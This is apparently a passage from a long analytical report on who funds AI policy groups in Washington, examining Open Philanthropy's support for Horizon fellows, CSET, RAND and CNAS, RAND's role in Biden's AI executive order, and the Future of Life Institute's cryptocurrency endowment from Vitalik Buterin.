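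David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary because he thought it suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group, paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation.

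There is little sign that Open Philanthropy meant to hide its role. It ran two rounds of recruitment under its own name and published the first cohort's names and hosts. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) lists the same grant. But once the programme took Horizon's name, a Senate aide could no longer tell from a fellow's job title who was paying. Bordelon asked Zwetsloot how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, but got no answer. Levine would not say how much the funder had spent on fellows since the first grant, because the number was "in flux". Skaggs's case for fuller disclosure was therefore stronger than his suspicion about why Horizon existed.

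### Neglect of present harms

Raji and Venkatasubramanian's main fear was that lawmakers preoccupied with human extinction would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and weakened privacy. This objection would hold even if no one profited. Raji called the funder's preoccupation "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing".

RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Levine said that many of the funder's AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Zwetsloot later told the Chronicle that fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of subject Raji wanted Congress to consider.

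Whether this answers the complaint depends on how much attention Congress has to give. Venkatasubramanian believed that "we get one shot" before lawmakers move on. If he was right, every hearing about AI-made pathogens displaces one about discriminatory software. This was his impression of how Capitol Hill works, and he had no evidence that a particular bill had lost out.

He was also a party to the dispute, since he had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which takes the other approach. Civil rights and consumer groups had begun to organise on the same side. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this alliance had far less money and discipline than Open Philanthropy's grantees. Much of the article is about that imbalance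 between two camps with different priorities for Congress, and its criticism of the shared funding is most persuasive on this point.

Both camps agreed that the fellows filled a gap. Zwetsloot said that government offices needed permanent experts of their own, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them. He hoped programmes like Horizon's would become unnecessary, but that has not happened. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone to work solely on AI until Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised such a job that October. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was recruiting that summer for fellows to start in 2027.

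### Whether the programme selected for belief

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that neither organization screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Levine added that even while Open Philanthropy housed the project, it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement".

Bordelon had an August 2022 document that complicated the first answer. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also praised "ideological diversity" and said candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview. By the time of the article, that language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

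Open Philanthropy had been blunter when it advertised the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion site. The first quality it looked for in 2021 was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. For the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still put alignment with its priorities first. The Technology Policy Fellowship account on the forum posted the application prompts, including one about how the applicant's plans fitted with Open Philanthropy's goals. The organisers also said their selection would differ from that of TechCongress and AAAS because they would be "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's long-term focus.

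These posts are hard to reconcile with a flat denial, though a narrower denial could still be true. An applicant can care about the long-term effects of AI without expecting it to kill anyone, and Horizon may have dropped the criterion once it chose fellows by itself. But the 2022 call was for placements that started in 2023, so some of the people Bordelon was writing about probably joined through it.

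The evidence on Open Philanthropy's wider role is more mixed. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the relationship was hands-off from the beginning and that he ran the project independently. A separate team did handle much of the practical work. But under the published terms for the second round, a fellow who wanted to stay for another term needed the agreement of both Open Philanthropy and the host. The evidence shows that the funder looked for people who already shared its priorities, but not that it told fellows what to recommend, which would be a stronger form of direction.

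### How the story changed as it spread

The article travelled quickly. The left-wing online show The Young Turks (TYT (2023)) praised its "excellent reporting" on the day it appeared.

Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) retold Politico's story for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, without mentioning Horizon. Lazzaro called the staffers "Open Philanthropy-funded" fellows and left out the replies from Zwetsloot and Levine. Lazzaro presented the programme as "Silicon Valley forces" working on officials from the inside, then discussed the $69 million spent on federal lobbying in 2022 by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, none of which had paid for a fellow.

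A right-wing magazine, The New American, also made the story about corporate profit. Miguel (2023), in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, wrote that "deep-pocketed companies" were stoking fear of AI to obtain policies that would help their profits. The article also turned Raji's warning about the effect of licensing into an accusation about Open Philanthropy's motive. In Politico, Raji worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could entrench the big companies by pushing for licensing. In The New American, Raji "contends" that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would entrench those companies.

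The Daily Caller News Foundation was more careful with Politico's report and kept Levine's reply. But it added the partisan label "left-wing", which Bordelon had not used, even though it reported that two of the four senators with fellows were Republicans.

When the Washington Examiner returned to Horizon in 2025, it said little about licensing and focused on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow as supporting such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another as researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy top chips before foreign customers. The newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and Banks's office did not respond. The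 newspaper's inference, like Bordelon's, relied on where the fellow worked and did not establish what the fellow did there.

Stretton's complaint about the AI industry, which the newspaper reprinted, fits this policy less well. Export controls cost chipmakers sales, and Banks's office had been pressing Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, over its dealings with China. American AI developers might gain from priority access to chips, but Altman had argued that they were not short of them. Within two years, critics had linked the same fellowship to a policy that would supposedly protect AI companies and to one that would restrict their main supplier. Both policies are easier to explain by the funder's worries than by its holdings.

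### What is known about Horizon's funders

At the end of November 2023, Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had given Horizon grants to launch and that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The magazine named two of them, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot also said Horizon's policy was to refuse donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Neither he nor the magazine said how much each donor gave.

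Tax filings partly answer the question that Bordelon did not get answered. The largest known gift to Horizon is $11.8 million from Good Ventures, recorded for 2023. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon's total revenue that year as only $4.35 million, so Horizon must have booked most or all of the gift in a different year. That year was most likely 2022, for which Give Freely's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* lists gross receipts of $11.94 million. If so, Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money Horizon received in its first year, and at least 72 percent of what it received through the end of 2023.

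The known share fell after that. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, 39 percent of it from Good Ventures. Other donors may have been responding to the programme's results. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reported more than 50 placements and said that every fellow who completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

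The next two names on Grantable's list are the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $6.5 million. Both manage donor-advised funds for other people, and the filings list the manager instead of the donor. The $14 million could have come from people with no connection to Moskovitz and Tuna, or partly from the couple, since Open Philanthropy's group of grantmaking bodies includes donor-advised funds. If all of it was theirs, their share would be about 86 percent. A critic can assume the higher figure, and Horizon cannot disprove it without identifying the donors.

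## RAND and Georgetown's CSET in the reporting on AI influence

Horizon also placed fellows at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation and CSET at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy funded both institutions directly as well. CSET got nearly its whole budget from Open Philanthropy, while RAND, which gets most of its revenue from government contracts, received gifts in spring 2023 worth about 3 percent of its revenue that year. Although CSET was far more dependent on Open Philanthropy, most of the serious accusations concerned RAND, because its staff had helped the White House write rules on AI.

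### CSET's one large donor

Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019. It argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority" and that a single-minded race for it could make accidents and arms races worse. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow and wanted officials to have good advice by then.

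In the same document, Open Philanthropy listed doubts about the grant. It worried that CSET might prompt regulation of AI by drawing attention to the subject, and that such regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". This suggests that the grant was not meant to bring about regulation, although Open Philanthropy's views may have changed by 2023.

Another doubt concerned CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He went to the Biden White House in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million for CSET, on top of $8 million in January, so its support evidently did not depend on him. Open Philanthropy also had ties to the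 centre through Helen Toner, a former member of its staff who became CSET's first director of strategy.

The three grants total $101.9 million, slightly more than the $97 million that news reports usually give. The lower figure includes $42 million for the 2021 funding, the amount CSET announced that year. CSET also said then that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million.

CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors into bands by how much they have given, with Open Philanthropy alone above $10 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the total was between about 61 percent, if every other donor gave the most its band allows, and about 93 percent, if each gave the least. The lower figure is unlikely because it requires six donors to have given almost $10 million each. One of the six is the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* records a $3 million grant in 2022.

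CSET defends its funding by arguing that generous, long-term money gives researchers more freedom. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, said it let them pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". A spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico in 2023 that CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Murdick has a point, since a think tank that relies on short contracts has to please many clients, but one with a single big grant still has to get it renewed. Baker had earlier told the student newspaper The Hoya, in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, that the funder's trust in CSET to pursue the mission in the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental" to expanding the grant. Any grantee could say the same, but the funder's trust matters more at CSET because no other donor could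 have replaced the money.

### What share of RAND's money came from Open Philanthropy

Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. The following April, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy gave another $10 million in May for biosecurity, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

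Both gifts fell in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2023. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give total revenue of $501.7 million for that year, so the $15.5 million was 3.1 percent of revenue. Cause IQ lists a lower revenue figure from RAND's tax return, $467.2 million, which would make the share 3.3 percent.

Even a share that small could buy influence, because most of RAND's revenue pays for studies that clients have ordered. Federal agencies supplied 88 percent of its US contract and grant revenue in 2023. The chief executive has less money to spend on subjects of his own choosing. RAND received $74.6 million in contributions that year, and if it booked the two gifts as contributions, they made up about 21 percent of that total. They were also larger than all the contributions it had received the year before, $14.8 million. Open Philanthropy must have funded more than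 3 percent of RAND's spending on AI risk, and may have funded most of it, but the share can't be determined from accounts for the whole institution.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further gift of $10.5 million in October 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million for that centre, given some time after July 2024. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings, counts nine grants from Good Ventures across 2023 and 2024, totalling $39.3 million.

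Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a $2.5 million grant from May 2025, some of which went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. That September, RAND was awarded $10 million over three years for Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026). RAND's total by then was at least $51.8 million, about half of what CSET had received.

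Grantable's records go back to 2020 and show no gifts to RAND from Good Ventures before 2023, Matheny's first full year in charge. Open Philanthropy was backing him at least as much as RAND. When it announced the April 2023 gift, it wrote that it had been impressed by his work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House.

### Matheny's discretion and Alstott's proposal

A funder that lets the recipient decide how to spend a gift is not dictating policy, but the recipient's other commitments then matter more. In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At the same time, he was deciding how to spend money from an Anthropic investor and advising Congress on laws that would affect Anthropic.

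RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that the trust seat had gone through a conflict-of-interest review and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". This addresses the suspicion that Matheny stood to make money, but not the problem of divided loyalty, which also arose with Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sitting on Anthropic's board. Muehlhauser had recommended the April gift to RAND.

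The most damaging material in Politico's October report concerned Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND. On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay, a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen the plan. He also wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and its author's name off the public internet.

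Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted privacy because the plan was unfinished. People in Washington routinely share drafts privately, but a draft that has reached 40 staffers already functions as a finished proposal. The request for secrecy also gave some support to Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's complaint that "it's all kind of hidden".

Politico pointed out that Alstott sent the email in the same month as Open Philanthropy's first gift. The timing is weak evidence that the gift produced the plan. By the 19th, Alstott had a detailed document and had taken it to dozens of offices, so the work probably began before RAND had spent any of the money. Hiday said the year's gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations, and that its guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes".

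RAND's leaders also publicly argued for licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott testified about existential risks to a Senate subcommittee that September, and Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". If Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to hear these worries, it was succeeding, but Matheny and Alstott had apparently held them before it funded RAND.

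### What RAND contributed to Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. In mid-December Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. Politico relied on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*.

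The fullest official document on RAND's role is a letter from a hostile source, Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He sent it to Matheny in September 2024, and the committee published it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged, days before the signing, that RAND was helping the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico described a larger role, reporting that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

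Section 4 contained the order's main safety rules. As Cruz described them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, had to develop AI safety standards. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general-purpose model that someone could use for dangerous purposes, had to give the government information about its training and the results of safety tests.

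Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" policy recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. In a footnote, he told readers to compare the two documents, but he did not list the recommendations or match them to clauses in the order. Even if all six match, that would not prove that RAND wrote the clauses. Alstott testified six weeks before the signing, and RAND may already have sent the White House its drafts by then. Other advisers may also have wanted the same things. By its own account, RAND did recommend some of the provisions, but nobody has published the drafts that would show which sentences came from RAND.

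The order also required less than Alstott's April plan. The duties Cruz lists require companies to inform the government about their models, but not to get permission to build them. If the aim of the supposed influence operation was licensing, the result was much weaker.

The term "influence operation" came from the AI researcher in Politico's report, whom Liberty Nation quotes. The researcher thought RAND had gone beyond technical assistance by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), Hiday answered that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results. Most think tanks would be glad to be the first to recommend a policy that a president adopts. The researcher's complaint is stronger if RAND approached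 the White House with a plan its funder favoured, and weaker if officials asked for help. A request from officials is plausible because Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked at the White House.

Cruz's letter is less reliable about the funding. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He wrote that it had given RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023. That matches the April and October gifts combined, but the October gift of $10.5 million came in the month Biden signed the order and can't have paid for much of the drafting. To show that Matheny still sat on Anthropic's trust, Cruz cited only a company announcement from a year earlier. His point that Matheny also sat on the board of Horizon, which placed fellows at RAND, was better supported.

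In much of the letter, Cruz presented the order as a continuation of an alleged campaign to censor social media, and cited RAND's research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. He gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's role in the order and to identify everyone there who had worked on it.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2026, his administration was considering an executive order that would bring government and industry together on AI. Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) called this a "head-spinning policy pirouette". An administration that owed nothing to Open Philanthropy was moving towards policies it had once attacked, so rules of this kind evidently appeal to people outside the supposed network.

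### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

Members of Congress had questioned RAND's work much earlier. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST. Biden's order had led to a new AI Safety Institute at NIST, which planned to fund outside research. The six were Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman; Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat; and the leaders of two subcommittees, Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee.

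*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023), published by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, quotes the main passages of the committee leaders' letter to NIST. The members wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They noted that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They expected NIST to hold its grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, asked it to award the money transparently, and requested a briefing. They also praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI and did not ask it to abandon its AI safety institute.

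The letter does not name any organisation as a planned recipient. RAND appears only in the footnotes, where the members cited its report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. The passages that Foushee's office released do not mention Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz or effective altruism.

Politico linked the letter to RAND in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company, said that RAND was one of the groups NIST had in mind and that committee members and staff were worried about its ties to Open Philanthropy. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, would neither confirm nor deny that the letter was about RAND. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

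Vaughan did explain the complaint about process. On 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told the committee that the agency planned to give research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention these plans at a public meeting on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions.

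The members' concern about quality was reasonable whoever was paying, because outside experts should check a report on AI and biological weapons if it is going to shape national policy. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) covered the letter as a matter of transparency at NIST, which is closer to what the members wrote. Politico's sources may well have been right about RAND and the committee's private worries. But critics who cite the letter as a bipartisan warning about a billionaire's network are relying on Politico's reporting about the letter rather than the letter itself.

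### Do the grantees recommend the same policies?

One way to test the claim of common direction is to see whether grantees agree more than independent experts would. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington, is a third case. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $116,744 in 2020 for work by the researcher Paul Scharre. Its *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* lists another $101,187 for a working group. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists a much larger grant from July 2022, of about $5.15 million over three years.

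The three institutions have few official positions, so any comparison has to be between the views of the people who work there. CNAS says it takes no official positions, CSET says it does not advocate for policies, and Alstott's plan was explicitly not RAND's.

Licensing is the closest to a shared position among the grantees. Matheny and Alstott at RAND and Scharre at CNAS all supported it in 2023. CSET fits this pattern less well. Its representative, Murdick, testified alongside Alstott about long-term risks, but Politico, which was looking for support for licensing among the grantees, did not report any from him. Baker said some CSET researchers emphasize AI's present harms.

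Export controls on advanced chips are the policy most closely associated with CSET. Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the Biden White House and played an important part in designing the limits on chip sales to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, then a White House official, had hired Buchanan. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors did not cover it, whereas Horizon's donors do pay for its fellows.

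The Examiner noted that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. It also acknowledged that their ties to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating their views. Buchanan said he had carefully obeyed the law and ethics rules and took orders only from the president and his senior aides.

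Critics on the left object to the policy itself. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of promoting a hawkish agenda by presenting AI as a new arms race. CSET's later output gives this some support. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) highlights research on the Chinese military, testimony on protecting America's lead in AI, and analysis that informed congressional oversight of chip exports. But Open Philanthropy had given CSET its first grant partly because it thought Washington cared too much about technological superiority. Either the funder came to see controls on China as a way to reduce risk, or CSET's researchers followed their own interests. In both cases, CSET does not appear to have been carrying out its donor's original instructions.

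Not all of CNAS's work on China is hawkish, either. The working group funded by Open Philanthropy brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to prevent military AI from causing a war by mistake. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* describes unofficial Carnegie-funded talks with China and Russia on the same subject.

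The clearest difference is over open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run them. Alstott wanted to constrain the spread of advanced systems, and a licensing regime with that aim would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download one. CSET published analysis of how researchers use open-weight models to spur research and innovation. The two positions are compatible if only the most powerful models need a licence, but they give Congress arguments for different policies.

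CSET's staff sometimes disagree with both parties. In 2025 three of its researchers argued that a federal ban on state AI laws would stifle innovation and endanger national security, while a colleague called parts of the Trump administration's AI plan "quite promising".

The grantees' agreement is too patchy to show central direction, and personal connections explain much of it. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* notes that Matheny and Alstott worked together at two White House offices before they joined RAND. Matheny had also founded CSET and hired Buchanan from it. Open Philanthropy repeatedly funded institutions that Matheny led, and he worked with people who shared his concerns. Critics are right that this is a network, but they have not shown that Open Philanthropy told anyone in it what to recommend.

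### Who funds the three institutions now

CSET's list of gifts for 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy. That does not show that Open Philanthropy has stopped funding CSET, since their 2021 agreement ran through 2025 and CSET may still have been spending that money. The two largest donors listed for 2025 were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which gave at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $999,999. The named gifts add up to at least about $2.4 million, but the total could be higher because the top band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged over $14 million a year.

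The new donors also bring new conflicts of interest. Apple and Nvidia gave smaller sums in 2025, and Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET's researchers study, though its gift of under $15,000 is too small to matter much. But if Google's charity becomes one of CSET's main backers, critics could say that an AI company is paying for advice on AI policy, and they would have a stronger case than they had against Moskovitz. Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

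CNAS has had a mixture of funders for years. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* counts about $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, $4 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* lists $1.9 million from Good Ventures for AI policy in 2024, which may be an instalment of the 2022 grant. The next foundation grant on its list for that year was $505,000 from Carnegie. Good Ventures is therefore a major donor to CNAS's AI work, but defence companies have at least as strong a claim to be the think tank's patrons.

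RAND still gets most of its money from the federal government. Its *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, reports $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, excluding subcontracts and research RAND paid for itself. About 71 percent came from federal agencies, 13 percent from contributions and 7 percent from foundations. The donor list includes Jaan Tallinn, whose $1 million went to the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. He is a second large donor to the centre, but he is also another early investor in Anthropic.

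RAND's list also includes "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". This entry is relevant to Horizon's unidentified donors because the same trust gave Horizon $7.5 million. It proves that Coefficient Giving sends some of its grants through the trust, but not that Horizon's money came the same way. Horizon could settle the matter by labelling its donors as RAND does.

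## The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency endowment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could work on AI policy without money from Good Ventures. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million, more than six times the total of Open Philanthropy's three main grants to CSET.

FLI was a small organisation before Buterin's gift. It spent $468,809 in 2020, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which compiles its tax filings, and it had raised about $13.5 million in its first seven years. Open Philanthropy, which advises Moskovitz and Tuna, was never its main backer. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from SFF, so Open Philanthropy provided at most 14 percent of what FLI raised before the gift.

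### How joke tokens became cash

An anonymous founder who goes by Ryoshi launched the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in August 2020 and sent half of all the coins to Buterin. Fortune (2021) reported that Ryoshi wrote that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell.

Buterin had not asked for the coins. In a March 2026 account on X, which CoinDesk retold in *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, he said the creators had hoped to use his name in their marketing. The coins he held soon had a book value of over $1 billion, and he wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst. To access them, he had to phone his stepmother in Canada for a number and add it to another that he kept himself. He sold what he could, gave $50 million to GiveWell, and split the remaining coins between CryptoRelief, a Covid fund for India, and FLI.

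Selling a large share of a thinly traded coin usually makes its price collapse. Fortune reported that Shiba Inu fell 33 percent after Buterin's gift to the Indian fund, before the charities had sold much. Buterin therefore expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its half, but by his account it got roughly $500 million.

FLI's tax filings support that figure. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, nearly all of it Buterin's tokens, valued when they arrived. It also recorded losses on asset sales of $123.6 million that year and $90 million the next. The gift brought in about $457 million if all of those losses were on the tokens, or about $547 million if only the 2021 losses were. The roughly $660 million that news reports usually give is the tokens' value on paper, which is more than FLI ever had to spend.

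| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

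### Where the money is now

Judged only by its latest accounts, FLI was nearly broke at the end of 2025, with $5.7 million in assets, or about six weeks of spending.

FLI moved the money in 2022, when it gave $372.7 million to other charitable organisations, according to its *2023 financial statement*. The largest known transfer went to the Lightcone Foundation, a sister organisation separate from Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile built from tax data, lists $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for another sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation. Together, these two transfers account for only about half of the year's grants.

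Lightcone now pays for nearly everything the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from Lightcone and $36,821 from all other donors combined. FLI writes that it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base" and has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but although it has many donors, its income is hardly diversified.

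On paper, FLI depends on one source even more heavily than CSET or Horizon did. But FLI's own leaders run that source, so they are in effect funding FLI from a gift they already have. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also leads Lightcone, and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board.

FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as "functioning as an endowment", the accounting term for money that a board has chosen to set aside and can spend whenever it likes. In an endowment in the strict sense, the donor requires the charity to keep and invest the money and spend only the returns, but Buterin attached no such condition.

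The board seems to be spending the endowment. A fund that pays out 5 percent a year, a common rule for permanent endowments, would need more than $900 million to support FLI's 2025 budget. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, according to Siviq, a site that publishes data from nonprofits' tax filings. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists about $46 million in later grants. It dates them to 2026, but that is probably wrong, because the two that went to FLI closely match what FLI received in 2023 and 2024. After those grants and the $45.2 million for 2025, Lightcone would have had at most about $57 million left, not counting investment gains.

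Gains may have been large. Kindora also lists $174.4 million, which appears to be Lightcone's total assets at some later date. Even that would last less than four years at the 2025 rate of spending, although FLI's other sister organisations may hold more. FLI could therefore come to depend on outside donors within a few years unless it cuts spending or its investments do very well.

### A call for a pause and an advertising campaign

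In March 2023, FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Buterin's money removed a reason to hesitate, although the letter itself cost almost nothing to publish. A think tank that needs its grant renewed has to consider whether its funder wants to be associated with such a demand, and FLI had no such funder.

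Good Ventures' grantees could speak out to some extent. Two months after FLI's letter, one of them, the Center for AI Safety, organised its statement on extinction. But that statement contained no specific policy request, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it, whereas FLI had asked those companies to stop what they were doing.

FLI's later campaigning did need money. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, more than it spent on payroll. It also gathered about 90 leaders in New Orleans for a closed conference. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) reports that guests learned who else was coming only when they arrived. The meeting led to an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human," and a declaration signed by more than 700 public figures.

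The organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) look very different from Open Philanthropy's grantees. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and others. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations.

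This breadth answers the network charge better than anything FLI could say about its accounts. A teachers' union is funded by its members' dues and has its own reasons to worry about AI, so nobody can plausibly call it a front for a cryptocurrency fortune. But signing a declaration is free and advertising is expensive, so a coalition with hundreds of supporters can still rely on one of them to pay for its publicity.

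FLI is a charity, so US law forbids it from supporting candidates and limits how much it may lobby, but it can still buy advertisements about issues. The distinction between issue advertising and electoral politics matters to critics, who often list FLI alongside groups that give money to candidates.

### How critics describe the money

In March 2024, five months after its report on Horizon, Politico published an article about Buterin's gift to FLI, putting the sum at $660 million. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a critical profile, cites the article. The gift was an obvious subject because a group with a budget of under half a million dollars had become one of the richest in its field within a year, and few people in Washington had heard of the donor.

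A financial motive is harder to allege against the Future of Life Institute (FLI) than against Good Ventures. FLI says on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among those it refuses. Musk was FLI's best-known early donor and paid for its first grant programme.

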